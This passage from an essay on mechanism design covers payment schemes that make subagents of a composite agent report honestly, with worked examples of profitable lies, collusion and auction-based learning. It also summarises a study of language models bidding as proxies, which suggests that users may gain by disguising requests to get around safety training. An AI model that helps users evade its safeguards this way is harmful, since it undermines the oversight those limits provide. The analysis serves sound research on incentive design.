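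Without Alice, the others' values add up to 14 for Monday, 11 for Tuesday and 6 for Wednesday, so they would meet on Monday. Together they lose 3 if the meeting moves to Tuesday and 8 if it moves to Wednesday. These losses are the prices Alice faces for those days, and the same calculation gives prices for Bob and Cory.

| Price of each day | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Alice | 0 | 3 | 8 |
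| For Bob | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| For Cory | 9 | 0 | 2 |

If everyone is honest, they meet on Tuesday. Alice pays 3, Bob pays 1 and Cory pays nothing, so they net 5, 3 and 7. If Alice reports 2 for Tuesday instead of 8, she gets Wednesday, which is worth 10 to her, but she pays 8 and nets 2 instead of 5. Claiming that Wednesday is worth 100 would have the same result. If Cory told the earlier lie that moved the meeting to Monday, Cory would now pay 9 and net 2 instead of 7.

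Under any strategy-proof rule with payments, the others' reports set a subagent's price for each action, and the subagent gets whichever available action it likes best at those prices.

Nobody in this example ends up worse off than with no meeting, because nobody assigns a negative value to any day. But in the firm, finance might lose heavily from a launch that the other departments want. If its objection is too weak to stop the launch, finance pays nothing and receives no compensation.

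### Auctioning one item

Suppose the firm has hired a consultant for a week and only one department can use her. Sales values her time at 10, engineering at 8 and finance at 5. If sales took no part, engineering would get her and gain 8, so the pivotal payment for sales is 8. This is the second-price auction Vickrey proposed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

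Nisan compares the second-price auction with two more obvious arrangements. If the highest bidder got the consultant free, every department would exaggerate. If the winner paid its own bid, sales would want to bid just above engineering's 8, and would have to guess that number. In the second-price auction, a department's bid determines only whether it buys at the highest rival bid, and with an honest bid it buys exactly when that price is below its value. Engineering could win by bidding 12, but it would pay sales's bid of 10 for something it values at 8.

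Ngo suggested an auction in which subagents bid to carry out plans. A second-price auction is not generally strategy-proof here, because the losers also care which plan wins. Suppose Alice, Bob and Cory bid for the right to choose the meeting day. Winning is worth 10 to Alice if Cory would otherwise win and choose Monday, but only 2 if Bob would otherwise win and choose Tuesday. If the highest rival bid is 5, Alice should bid more than 5 when that bid is Cory's and less than 5 when it is Bob's, so her best bid depends on who her highest rival is. Pivotal payments avoid this problem because each subagent reports a value for every action.

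### What happens to the money

The aggregator cannot share out the 4 that the meeting scheme collects in equal thirds, because Bob could then gain by misreporting. If he is honest, he nets 3 plus his share of 1.33. Suppose he reports 7 for Monday instead of 3. Tuesday would still win, by 19 to 18, and Bob would still pay 1. Alice's payment would rise from 3 to 7, because Bob and Cory would appear to lose more by giving up Monday. The total collected would rise to 8, and Bob's share to 2.67.

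According to *Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont proved that no scheme can always choose the best action while also making truthful reporting a dominant strategy and having the payments add up to zero. Any surplus therefore has to go to someone whose report is not used in the choice, or to nobody.

Ruggiero Cavallo found that the aggregator can safely return part of the payment it collects. A refund that depends only on the others' reports does not change a subagent's incentives. In an auction with three bidders, each can receive a third of the second-highest bid among the other two. When the departments bid 10, 8 and 5 for the consultant, the firm refunds 1.67 each to sales and engineering and 2.67 to finance, returning 6 of the 8 it collected.

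Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that the whole surplus can stay in the group if honesty only has to be an equilibrium. Their scheme pays each subagent the decision's expected value to the others, calculated from its own report and the known probabilities of their reports. A subagent's report does not affect the payments to the others, so the subagent can help fund those payments without changing its incentives.

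For example, suppose two departments are deciding whether to hire a shared assistant. Each values the assistant at 3 or −2, with equal probability, and they hire if the sum of their reports is positive. If a department reports 3, they always hire, which is worth 0.5 on average to the other department, so the reporting department receives a payment of 0.5. If it reports −2, they hire only if the other reports 3, which is worth 1.5 on average to the other, so the reporting department receives 1.5. Each department funds the other's payment.

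| True value | Expected total if it reports 3 | Expected total if it reports −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

These totals leave out the department's payment to the other department, which its own report cannot change. Honesty is best in both rows if the other department is honest and the probabilities are right, but it is not a dominant strategy. A department that values the assistant at 3 and knows that the other will report 3 gains by reporting −2, since the hire goes ahead anyway and the department receives an extra 1.

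Even this weaker standard is hard to meet when participation is voluntary. *Mechanism Design* cites a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about one buyer and one seller with private values. In general, no scheme can make them trade exactly when trade is worthwhile, use no outside money, make honest reporting an equilibrium, and leave both willing to take part. This limit matters less for a composite agent whose subagents cannot leave.

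### What subagents could pay with

A firm can pay managers in money, but a composite agent made of drives, moral theories or software modules needs another currency. It could use budgets of influence over later decisions or claims on later reward.

Influence is a poor substitute for money in at least two ways. First, its value to a subagent depends on which decisions come next, so a subagent that expects nothing important will give up influence more readily than one that fears a crucial decision. Second, influence is relative, so if Alice gives up three votes in later decisions, Bob's and Cory's votes count for more and her payment stays in the group. Bob then has a reason to inflate her charge, as he did when the surplus came back in cash.

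Claims on later reward fit the assumptions better if every subagent values each unit of reward equally. Using them as payment can also affect which actions subagents propose.

Without linearity, Alice can gain by misreporting. Suppose she has so little currency left that paying 3 units hurts her as much as losing 9 on the meeting table's scale. Tuesday is worth 8 to her, so reporting truthfully would leave her at −1 after the payment. If she instead claimed to be indifferent among the three days, the meeting would be on Monday and she would be at 0.

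A common currency also affects how much each party's wishes count. A department with a large budget may be willing to pay twice as much as another for the same benefit, and the rule then gives that department's wishes more weight.

### Which other rules payments can support

The aggregator can weight people unequally. If it tripled Alice's values, the totals would be 14 for Monday, 35 for Tuesday and 36 for Wednesday, so Wednesday would win. The payments would also have to change, with Alice paying a third of what the others lose because of her, which is 1 for Tuesday and 2.67 for Wednesday. She would net 7 from Tuesday and 7.33 from Wednesday, so she would also prefer Wednesday.

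The aggregator can also add a fixed bonus to an action. If it added 6 to Monday because the best room was free, Monday would beat Tuesday by 20 to 19 in the unweighted total. In calculating payments, the bonus works like the report of an extra, always truthful subagent.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that there are often no other possibilities. As Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state his theorem, suppose there are at least three actions, each can win, and subagents may assign any numbers to them. If some system of payments makes truth dominant, the rule must choose the action that maximises

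*w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*) + *b*(*a*)

Here *v*ᵢ(*a*) is subagent *i*'s value for action *a*, *w*ᵢ is a fixed weight and *b*(*a*) is a fixed bonus. No weight is negative, and at least one is positive.

Roberts' theorem is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for decisions with payments. Payments let a designer divide the weight among subagents in any proportion, rather than giving one subagent all the power, but the designer must still add up the subagents' weighted values. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts' proof somewhat "magical" and offer a new one. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, give two more.

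As with rankings, the result needs at least three actions. Marchant and Mishra note in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* that it fails with two. Majority voting between two actions is an exception because it does not add up values.

The theorem rules out some attractive aims, such as protecting the worst-off subagent by choosing the action whose lowest reported value is highest. Suppose subagent A reports 4 for *x* and 6 for *y*. If subagent B values them at 1 and 0, the rule chooses *x*. If B values them at 10 and 8, the rule chooses *y*, even though B now favours *x* by 2 instead of 1. For B to report honestly in both cases, B's payment for *x* would have to exceed its payment for *y* by at most 1 in the first case and at least 2 in the second. But the difference must be the same in both cases, because it can depend only on A's report.

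### Monotonicity in differences

The last example breaks a condition that is the counterpart, for payments, of monotonicity for rankings. In Nisan's version of monotonicity, a subagent can move the choice from *x* to *y* only by switching from ranking *x* above *y* to ranking *y* above *x*. With payments, the condition requires only that, when a subagent moves the choice from *x* to *y*, its value for *y* has not fallen relative to its value for *x*.

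The proof uses the prices that the others' reports set for *x* and *y*. With the old values *v*, the subagent must like *x* at least as much as *y* after paying. With the new values *u*, it must like *y* at least as much as *x*. In symbols, where *p* is the price:

- *v*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*y*) − *p*(*y*)
- *u*(*y*) − *p*(*y*) ≥ *u*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)

Adding the two lines cancels the prices and leaves *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*).

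Alice's lie could not change the decision under the condition for rankings, but it can under the looser condition for payments, because her report raised Wednesday's value relative to Tuesday's.

Roberts used a version for whole profiles, which he called positive association of differences. If every subagent's value for the chosen action rises by more than its value for any other action, the chosen action must stay chosen.

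This condition also restores a form of independence. Mishra and Sen prove that if everyone's values for *x* and *y* stay the same, changes in their values for other actions cannot turn a win for *x* into a win for *y*, except when *x* and *y* tie. If *x* won in one profile and *y* in the other, we could lower each subagent's value for every other action to the smaller of its values in the two profiles. This cannot hurt either winner, so both *x* and *y* would be eligible to win in the resulting profile, which is possible only if they tie.

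Payments therefore relax the restriction to rankings, one of Vickrey's three conditions. The comparison of *x* with *y* can now depend on how strongly subagents prefer one to the other, but it still cannot depend on what they report about *z*.

When the values that subagents may report are limited, payments can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy under some further rules. Mishra and Sen repeat an example from earlier work in which two subagents value *a*, *b* and *c* between 0 and 1. The rule deducts 1.5 from *a*'s total and chooses the option with the highest total, except that it chooses *c* whenever the first subagent prefers *c* to *b* by at least 0.5 and the second prefers *b* to *c* by at least 0.5. If the first reports 0.1 for *b* and 0.7 for *c*, and the second reports 0.9 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*, the rule chooses *c* although *b* has the higher total. No fixed weights and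 bonuses reproduce this rule, but payments can still make truthful reporting a dominant strategy under it.

Such exceptions depend on treating some actions differently from others. Mishra and Sen prove that a rule that treats all actions alike must maximise a weighted sum of the subagents' values, even when those values have upper and lower limits. They think equal treatment is reasonable for a city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts's theorem to some cases where subagents do not value money linearly. In those cases, the rule must maximise a weighted sum of what subagents are willing to pay, if nobody loses by taking part and the aggregator never pays anyone.

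### Collusion, spite and limited budgets

The Groves proof covers a single subagent that cares only about its own total and can pay what it owes, and each of these conditions can fail.

If Alice and Bob both report 100 for Tuesday, the meeting stays on Tuesday and neither pays anything, because Tuesday would still win if either one's report were removed. Alice gains 3 and Bob gains 1. Collusion can also change the decision. If Alice and Cory both report 100 for Wednesday, they get Wednesday and pay nothing. Alice ends up with 10 instead of 5 and Cory with 6 instead of 7, so both are better off if Alice gives Cory 2. Bob gets nothing, and the group's true total falls from 19 to 16.

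Pivotal payments are vulnerable to coordinated lies by groups, unlike majority rule and the median, which resist them at least when preferences are suitably restricted. A department that could take part under two names could coordinate such lies by itself.

*Foundations of Computational Agents* adds the condition that participants do not care about one another's utilities or payments. Bob's false report of 7 for Monday raised Alice's payment from 3 to 7 and cost him nothing, even without a refund. If Bob and Alice headed rival departments, he might tell that lie to reduce her budget.

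Limited budgets cause a different problem, because capping payments can reward misreporting. If nobody can pay more than 2, the aggregator might cap each payment at that amount. An honest Alice would then get Tuesday, pay 2 and net 6. By understating her value for Tuesday, she would get Wednesday for the same payment and net 8. She gains because a payment that has reached the cap no longer rises with the harm to the others.

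### Reporting through an intermediary

The revelation principle assumes an intermediary that plays perfectly for each subagent. A real intermediary may still be learning how to play, or may have to obey restrictions, and a subagent can then gain by lying to it.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a software agent how much an item is worth to them. The agents bid against each other in a long series of auctions, as advertising software does. Each agent learns by multiplicative weights, a method that starts by trying all bids about equally often and shifts towards those that would have earned more.

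In a simulated second-price auction between learning agents with values of 1 and 0.5, the first agent won almost every time but paid only about 0.27 on average, not the 0.5 it would have paid if both had bid their true values. Once the second agent always loses, all its bids earn zero, so it learns nothing more and keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in the long run the winner's average payment is always below the second-highest value.

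Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who reports 0.5. If the user truthfully reports 0.4, the agent soon loses every auction. If the user reports 1, the agent wins at a price of about 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 each time. Misreporting can pay because the auction is strategy-proof for the agent that places the bids, not for the user who reports a value to it.

The result reverses in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids. The losing agent learns to bid close to its reported value, and the winning agent learns to bid just above that bid. Users therefore pay the prices of an ideal second-price auction and have no reason to lie. The proof covers a wide class of learning methods but assumes that the bidding settles into a stable pattern. The second-price result may be weaker in practice, since Kolumbus and Nisan expect prices to fall less when many advertisers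 compete.

A user can gain in this way because the false report changes how the other agents learn to behave. The companion paper *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit, and each earns a profit of 1/36 when both report honestly. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When each firm chooses its best lie given the other's, each earns only 1/50. The paper also proves that even a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misinforming its agent, if it would benefit from committing first to some other action and the range of reports it can make is wide enough.

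Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general test for such intermediaries, which he calls proxies. It compares the user's expected payoff after an honest report with the highest expected payoff that any report could have produced. The difference is the most the user can gain by lying. This is almost true by definition, because a report affects the payoff only through what the proxy does. But the test separates a proxy's skill from its effect on honesty, since a proxy that always does the same useless thing gives nobody a reason to lie.

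Dube's main theorem concerns restrictions on a proxy, such as a cap on its bids. Take the action that is best for the user among those the unrestricted proxy could reach, and suppose no other is equally good. No restriction can have all three of these properties:

- After an honest report, the proxy does something other than the best action.
- Honest reporting is still optimal for the user.
- Some report still leads to the best action.

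If some report leads to the user's best action but the honest report does not, the user gains by misreporting. For example, suppose a user's best bid is half of the item's true value, but the proxy may bid only 40% of the reported value. A user who values the item at 200 wants a bid of 100, but an honest report leads to a bid of 80. Reporting 250 raises the bid to 100.

Dube tested this with 25 language models from five companies. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival bid drawn uniformly from 0 to 300. Without telling the model, Dube reduced every bid above 40 to 40 plus 0.4 times the excess. A client with a true value of 200 typically got a bid of 100, which this rule reduced to 64, for an expected gain of about 29. If the client had reported a value of 380 instead, the reduced bid would have been 100 and the expected gain about 33.

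On average over the true values tested, clients could gain by exaggerating to any of the 25 models. Seventeen models produced identical figures because they all bid half the reported value, up to the rival's maximum. Those figures follow from the formula for the cap, so the experiment mainly confirms that the models bid sensibly. Dube suggests that safety training may work like such a cap, so that users may gain by disguising their requests, but he imposed the cap himself and did not measure any model's own safety restrictions.

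He also tested two ways to restore honest reporting. Capping every bid at 40 removed the incentive to lie to any of the models, but it ruled out the best bid and cost clients about 16 on average. In the other test, five of the models chose from a short menu of permitted bids that included the best one. Four chose the best bid after an honest report, so their clients had no reason to lie. The fifth, GPT-4o, usually bid too much, so its clients could gain by understating their values.

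## Inflated proposals when the reward is shared

Pivotal payments require every subagent to put a value on every action. In many composite agents, each subagent only proposes its own plan and states the reward it expects from it. The aggregator carries out the plan with the highest stated reward, then sees what that plan earned but not what the rejected plans would have earned.

Suppose subagent 1's plan is worth 6 and subagent 2's is worth 10. If both report honestly, the composite agent chooses subagent 2's plan. Subagent 1 could get its own plan chosen by claiming it is worth 11, but whether it benefits from doing so depends on how the composite agent divides the reward.

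### One lie under four reward rules

| Reward rule | Subagent 1 if it claims 6 | Subagent 1 if it claims 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen proposer keeps half and the other gets nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Both get half, whichever plan is chosen | 5 | 3 |
| The winner pays its own claim and keeps the reward | 0 | −5 |
| The winner pays the second-highest claim and keeps the reward | 0 | −4 |

A firm that pays a bonus only to the department whose project goes ahead is using the first rule. Subagent 1 gains 3 by lying, but the composite agent earns 6 instead of 10. Subagent 2 can then claim 12, and subagent 1 can respond by claiming 13. Even a subagent whose plan is worth 1 has a reason to exaggerate, since half of any reward is better than nothing, and the claims soon stop reflecting what the plans are worth.

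Under the second rule, subagent 1 gets half of the reward either way, so it loses by replacing a reward of 10 with one of 6.

The last two rules treat the claims as bids. Under the third, winners pay their own bids, so subagent 1 would pay 11 for a plan that earns 6. But subagent 2 would rather bid just above its rival than bid honestly, like sales in the auction for the consultant. If it underestimates its rival's bid and bids 5, the worse plan wins. The fourth rule is a second-price auction for the right to carry out a plan. With honest bids, subagent 2 wins, pays 6 and keeps 4. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if subagents care only about their own earnings.

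Letting the winning proposer keep the whole reward also gives it more reason to work hard. Suppose extra effort would cost the proposer 3 and raise the reward by 4. A proposer that keeps half the reward would gain only 2 from the effort, so it won't make it, but one that keeps the whole reward will. *Efficient Teamwork* (Csóka) describes this as selling the project to whoever carries it out.

Csóka also shows how a contractor can back an uncertain claim by tying its payment to the outcome. A client gains $10 more from early completion than from late completion. A contractor asks for $20 and says that it has a 50% chance of finishing early. Csóka's client ignores the claim and treats the offer as late completion for $20. The contractor can instead ask for $25 if it finishes early and $15 if it finishes late, which leaves the client equally well off either way. The contractor then averages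 $20 if its chance of finishing early really is 50%, but only $18 if it is 30%.

### When a subagent prefers its own plan

Sharing the reward equally works less well when a subagent likes its own plan for other reasons, such as the prestige or the extra staff that come with it. Suppose subagent 1 gets a private benefit *b* whenever its plan is chosen, as well as a share *s* of the reward. Honesty gives it 10*s* and lying gives it 6*s* + *b*, so it lies when *b* is greater than 4*s*. With a half share, it lies when *b* is above 2. In general, a subagent inflates its claim when

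*b* > *s* × (the reward lost by choosing its plan)

The condition is easier to meet when more subagents divide the reward. With ten equal shares, a private benefit of 0.5 would be enough. The condition is also easier to meet when the plans are close in value, because lying then loses little reward. A subagent never knowingly lowers the total reward by more than *b*/*s*. If subagent 1 has a half share and a private benefit of 1, it will not lie for a plan whose reward is more than 2 below the best plan's.

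The private benefit may deserve some weight in the decision. If *b* is 3, plan 1 is worth 9 to the two subagents together and plan 2 is worth 10, so subagent 1's lie leaves the pair worse off. If *b* is 5, plan 1 is worth 11 and is the better plan. Equal sharing leads to the wrong plan whenever *b* is between 2 and 4. The second-price auction avoids this mistake, because subagent 1 would bid 6 + *b* and win only if *b* were above 4. But the aggregator could no longer read the bid as a forecast of what the plan will earn.

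*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) argues that private interests of this kind are common. Schemes for paying forecasters usually assume that forecasters do not care how the decision-maker uses the forecast, but a firm that runs an internal prediction market may base its strategy on its own employees' predictions. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists compensation among the known remedies and credits it to Craig Boutilier. If subagent 1's private benefit is 3, for example, the aggregator could pay it 3 whenever its plan is not chosen. But the aggregator would have to know the size of the benefit, which subagent 1 would have a reason to overstate.

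### Common reward and Groves pay

If subagents have no private benefits, sharing the reward equally gives them all the same goal. Each then does best by being honest if the others are honest, because the aggregator picks the plan that earns the most. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, but it isn't a dominant strategy, because a subagent may do better by lying to offset another's lie.

Suppose a third subagent claims 12 for a plan that is worth 2, and each subagent gets a third of the reward. If subagent 2 honestly claims 10, plan 3 goes ahead and subagent 2 gets 0.67. If it claims 13, its own plan goes ahead and it gets 3.33. Subagent 2's lie helps everyone, including subagent 3. But subagent 2 has to know that plan 3 is bad and guess how much to claim. If subagent 1 does the same and claims 14, plan 1 goes ahead instead.

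Groves's *Incentives in Teams* removes the reason for such counter-lies by basing each subagent's reward on the others' reports instead of their results. If a subagent's own plan is chosen, its reward depends on what the plan actually earns. Otherwise, its reward depends on what the chosen plan's proposer said that plan would earn. When plan 3 is chosen, subagent 2's reward is based on the reported 12, although the plan earns only 2. Subagent 2's reward would be based on only 10 if its own plan were chosen, so it has no reason to report more than 12 to get that plan chosen.

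The pivotal version of this scheme is the second-price auction. Subagent 3 then gets 2 − 10, a loss of 8, and subagent 1 in the two-plan example would lose 4 by claiming 11.

Groves pay makes honesty a dominant strategy, but if a subagent overclaims anyway, the others have no reason to intervene. The composite agent then carries out plan 3 and earns 2, whereas under a common reward subagent 2 might have prevented this. Groves pay seems the better choice if false claims are mostly deliberate, since the loss of 8 deters them. If they are mostly honest mistakes, a common reward has some advantage because it gives the other subagents a reason to correct them.

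Some plans need several subagents, and the best combination depends on details that only they know. Csóka's example is a project that earns 20 if two tasks both succeed and nothing otherwise. Agent A can do the first task for 5. Agent B would charge 6 for it but can wait and cancel for free. Agents C and D each have an even chance of succeeding at the second task. C is cheaper by 1, but D finds out sooner whether it has succeeded. The cheaper pair, A and C, would earn 3 on average after costs. B and D would earn 4, because B starts only if D has succeeded.

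Csóka's second-price scheme covers each chosen agent's reported costs and adds the amount by which that agent's offer raises the total. Without B's offer, or without D's, the best total would be 3, so B and D each get 1 extra. Reporting truthfully is then an equilibrium. D also bears the whole risk of its own task. Before the extra payment, it receives 10 if it succeeds and pays 4 if it fails, which leaves the project's owner equally well off either way.

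### Paying for a recommendation

A composite agent may have one subagent, such as a planning department, that understands all the available plans. The agent can ask this expert which plan is best and what will happen if that plan goes ahead. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to reward the expert when the agent always follows the recommendation and so sees only the recommended plan's result.

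The usual way to pay a forecaster is with a scoring rule, a formula that gives honest forecasts the highest expected score. With the Brier score, in one common version, an honest forecaster expects a score of 1 for an outcome that is certain and 0.5 for a coin toss. Suppose plan 1 always earns 6, while plan 2 earns 0 or 20 with equal chance. Plan 2 earns more on average, but an expert paid by the Brier score will recommend plan 1 because its result is easier to predict.

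Oesterheld and Conitzer call a payment rule proper if the expert can do no better than to recommend the best plan and forecast honestly. They prove that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended plan's expected value. It cannot also give the expert a positive reason to reveal, for example, the chance that plan 2 earns nothing.

They also prove that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. A fixed share is enough to get a good recommendation, because the expert then wants the reward to be as large as possible. To learn the plan's expected value as well, the decision-maker can sell shares at a rising price. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it expects that share to pay, so the number it buys reveals its estimate.

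Suppose an expert who claims a plan is worth *m* buys *m* shares for a total of *m*²/2, and each share pays the whole reward. The expert's expected profit is then as follows.

| | Claims 6 | Claims 10 | Claims 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommends plan 1 (worth 6)** | 18 | 10 | 5.5 |
| **Recommends plan 2 (worth 10)** | 42 | 50 | 49.5 |

The expert does best by recommending plan 2 and claiming 10. The decision-maker can divide every number by 1,000 to make the scheme affordable without changing the incentives. The price list must be the same for every plan. The first of the four reward rules fails because each subagent has a stake only in its own plan, not in whichever plan goes ahead.

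With several experts paid in this way, honesty is a Nash equilibrium whatever each of them knows. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such schemes must lack some attractive features of prediction markets. No expert may profit when the project goes badly, so nobody can bet against it. The scheme also cannot pay experts according to how far they change the decision-maker's mind. Two experts with the same final estimates must expect the same pay, even if one's information changed the decision and the other's turned out to be useless. These results assume that the other experts' reports do not rule out anything that an expert might know. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest addressing this by paying each expert according to how valuable its information was expected to be in advance.

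A decision-maker who wants full forecasts for every plan can choose a plan at random. In a scheme that Oesterheld and Conitzer credit to Chen, Kash and colleagues, every plan has some chance of being chosen, and the expert's score is divided by that chance. If plan 1 has a 1 in 100 chance, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100 when that plan is chosen. The expert's average score is therefore the same as if the decision-maker had tried every plan and scored each forecast. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same scaling to reward learning agents that advise a decision-maker. However, the decision-maker must sometimes carry out a plan it knows is bad.

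*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids randomness by having at least two experts compete. Their scores sum to zero, and the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks its best action. Experts no longer gain by steering it towards a predictable plan, because a plan that is easy for one expert to predict is easy for its rivals too. The proof assumes that a second expert can supply the correct forecast when the first gives a false one. This is reasonable for advisers with the same information, but less so for subagents that each understand only their own plan.

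### Bidding for control

A composite agent that makes many decisions can use each subagent's record to limit what that subagent may promise next. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes such an agent. Its subagents are hypotheses about how to act, and in every round each one recommends an action and promises a reward.

1. Each subagent has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is lower.
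2. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward.
3. Every subagent then receives a small allowance.

Suppose subagent 1 has 11 in its account and subagent 2 has 10. Subagent 1 bids 11 for its plan, earns 6 and is left with 6. In the next round it can bid only slightly more than 6, so subagent 2 wins with 10, earns 10 and loses nothing. Subagent 1 cannot repeat the lie until its allowance has built up again.

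The allowances shrink over time so that each subagent's total grows without limit while the average given out per round falls towards zero. For example, subagent *i* could receive 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Every subagent therefore keeps getting chances to prove itself, but they become rarer.

As a result, the agent does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Every broken promise takes money out of the winner's account, and no account that has been positive can become negative, so the total shortfall cannot exceed the total allowance. The agent also has good grounds for rejecting a subagent. If a subagent keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate and keeps losing the auction, its balance must be too low to back its promises, so it must have spent all of its growing allowance on promises it failed to keep.

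Together these imply that if some option reliably gives a reward of at least 10, and one subagent can identify it, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least 10. A subagent that recommends this option and promises 10 never loses money, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

These results hold whatever the subagents want and however they choose their promises. Honesty is still not a dominant strategy, since a subagent that wanted to build up its balance would bid less than it expected to earn. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this auction for its simplicity and note that a second-price auction would also work. A subagent with a private benefit also loses influence over time. If subagent 1 always bids 3 more than its plan earns, its balance falls by 3 each time it wins.

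The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so it gives little protection if one early lie can do great damage. It also covers only the reward from the current decision, so a subagent that wins by spoiling later opportunities incurs no penalty for the harm.

### Programs that learn by auction

Computer scientists built auctions among the parts of a program long before they had such guarantees. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Holland's bucket brigade of 1985, in which simple agents bid for the right to act and each winner paid its bid to the previous winner. The agent that used an opportunity thus paid the agent that had set it up, and a reward at the end of a task gradually reached the agents that had made it possible.

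Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* described a market called Hayek, in which the price of using an agent came to estimate the future reward from using it. Agents that went broke left the market, and new ones could enter if they did better than their direct competitors. Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) tested the Hayek machine on Blocks World, a simulated puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and reported that the machine learned to solve harder problems than any earlier learning algorithm.

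According to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that the bidding in these systems leads to the best overall behaviour. They replaced the first-price auction with a second-price one. If each agent valued winning at the total reward that would follow from its action, with the best possible choices afterwards, bidding that value would be a dominant strategy and the best policy would result.

In practice, the agents do not know these values. In Chang and colleagues' market, a winner receives the immediate reward plus the winning bid in the next round. The value of winning now therefore depends on how others will bid later, and truthful bidding is only a Nash equilibrium.

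The market has other equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to beat it, so neither has a reason to change its bid. High bids can also create a bubble. The previous winner receives the highest bid, but the new winner pays only the second-highest, so an agent can bid far too much at no cost to itself and mislead the agents that bid before it.

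Chang and colleagues address this by giving every agent a clone that can do exactly the same thing. The two highest bids are then equal at the truthful equilibrium, so each winner pays what the previous winner receives. Competition from the clones also discourages agents from bidding too high or too low.

In one experiment, the agents had to move along a row of six positions to a reward of 0.8 at the far end. The societies without clones failed to learn the best route, and a version with clones learned it fastest. In another experiment, agents with skills such as opening a door or walking to a goal had to adjust when the reward moved to a different goal. The society with clones adapted faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills.

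*Economy of Minds* extends Baum's machine to language models. All its agents run on the same model but have different prompts, and each has a bid and a balance. An agent's prompt determines whether it is eligible to act in the current situation, and the highest eligible bidder takes control. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction. This is evidence that the auction helps the agents coordinate, but it doesn't show whether they bid honestly.

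### Shares set by the other subagents

All these rules assume that the aggregator can tell who earned the reward. When several subagents have worked on a plan together, they may be the only ones who know who contributed what. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) proposes letting the members of a group divide the reward by grading one another.

Each member grades every other member but not itself. The aggregator scales each member's grades so that they add up to the whole reward. A member's share is the sum of the scaled grades it receives, divided by the number of members. Its own grades do not affect this share, so it cannot gain by marking down its rivals. Honest grading is already a dominant strategy, but only because a member receives the same share however it grades.

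Carvalho and Larson give members a positive reason to be honest by adding a score based on Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. Each member also predicts how the others will grade each colleague. A member gains points for accurate predictions and for giving a grade that is more common than the group predicted. If half the members give a colleague a top grade when the group expected only a quarter to do so, those who gave it score well. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so a member will usually expect its true opinion to be more common than the group predicts.

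With this score, honesty is strictly the best choice for each member who believes that the others are honest, but it is no longer a dominant strategy. In one of Carvalho and Larson's examples, six agents grade each other 1 or 2 and divide a reward of 1,000. Agent D gives agent A a 1. All the agents predict that 80% of A's grades will be 1s, but two of the five are 2s, so 2 is the surprisingly common grade. If D had given A a 2, D's share would have risen from 166 to about 188. So if D thought that A deserved a 1 but knew what the others would report, it would have had a reason to lie.

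The proof requires a group large enough that one grade barely changes the overall pattern, and members who start with the same beliefs about how grades are distributed. As a rule of thumb, Carvalho and Larson suggest that a group of n members use at most √(n − 2) possible grades. Six members could then use two grades, but a firm with three departments could use only one, which would convey no information. Carvalho and Larson prove that the shares always add up to the reward, yet in their simulations the scheme paid out too much when there were few members and many grades.

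Carvalho and Larson leave collusion for future work. In the same example, agent A gives D a grade of 1. A grade of 2 would have raised D's share by about 18 and barely reduced A's own, so D could easily have paid A for the better grade.

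## How often misreports pay, and whether people and AI systems find them

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that lies that benefit the liar are hard to rule out. How much this matters depends on how many profiles allow such a lie, how hard it is to find, and whether the subagents find and use it. Some rules allow such lies but make them hard to find, and people often lie under rules where lying cannot help them.

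### How many profiles allow a profitable lie

In the earlier example of majority rule with A as the default, some subagent could gain by misreporting in 24 of the 216 profiles. But if we draw a profile, a subagent and a ranking for it to report, all at random, the report makes that subagent better off in only 36 of 3,888 cases, or about 0.9%.

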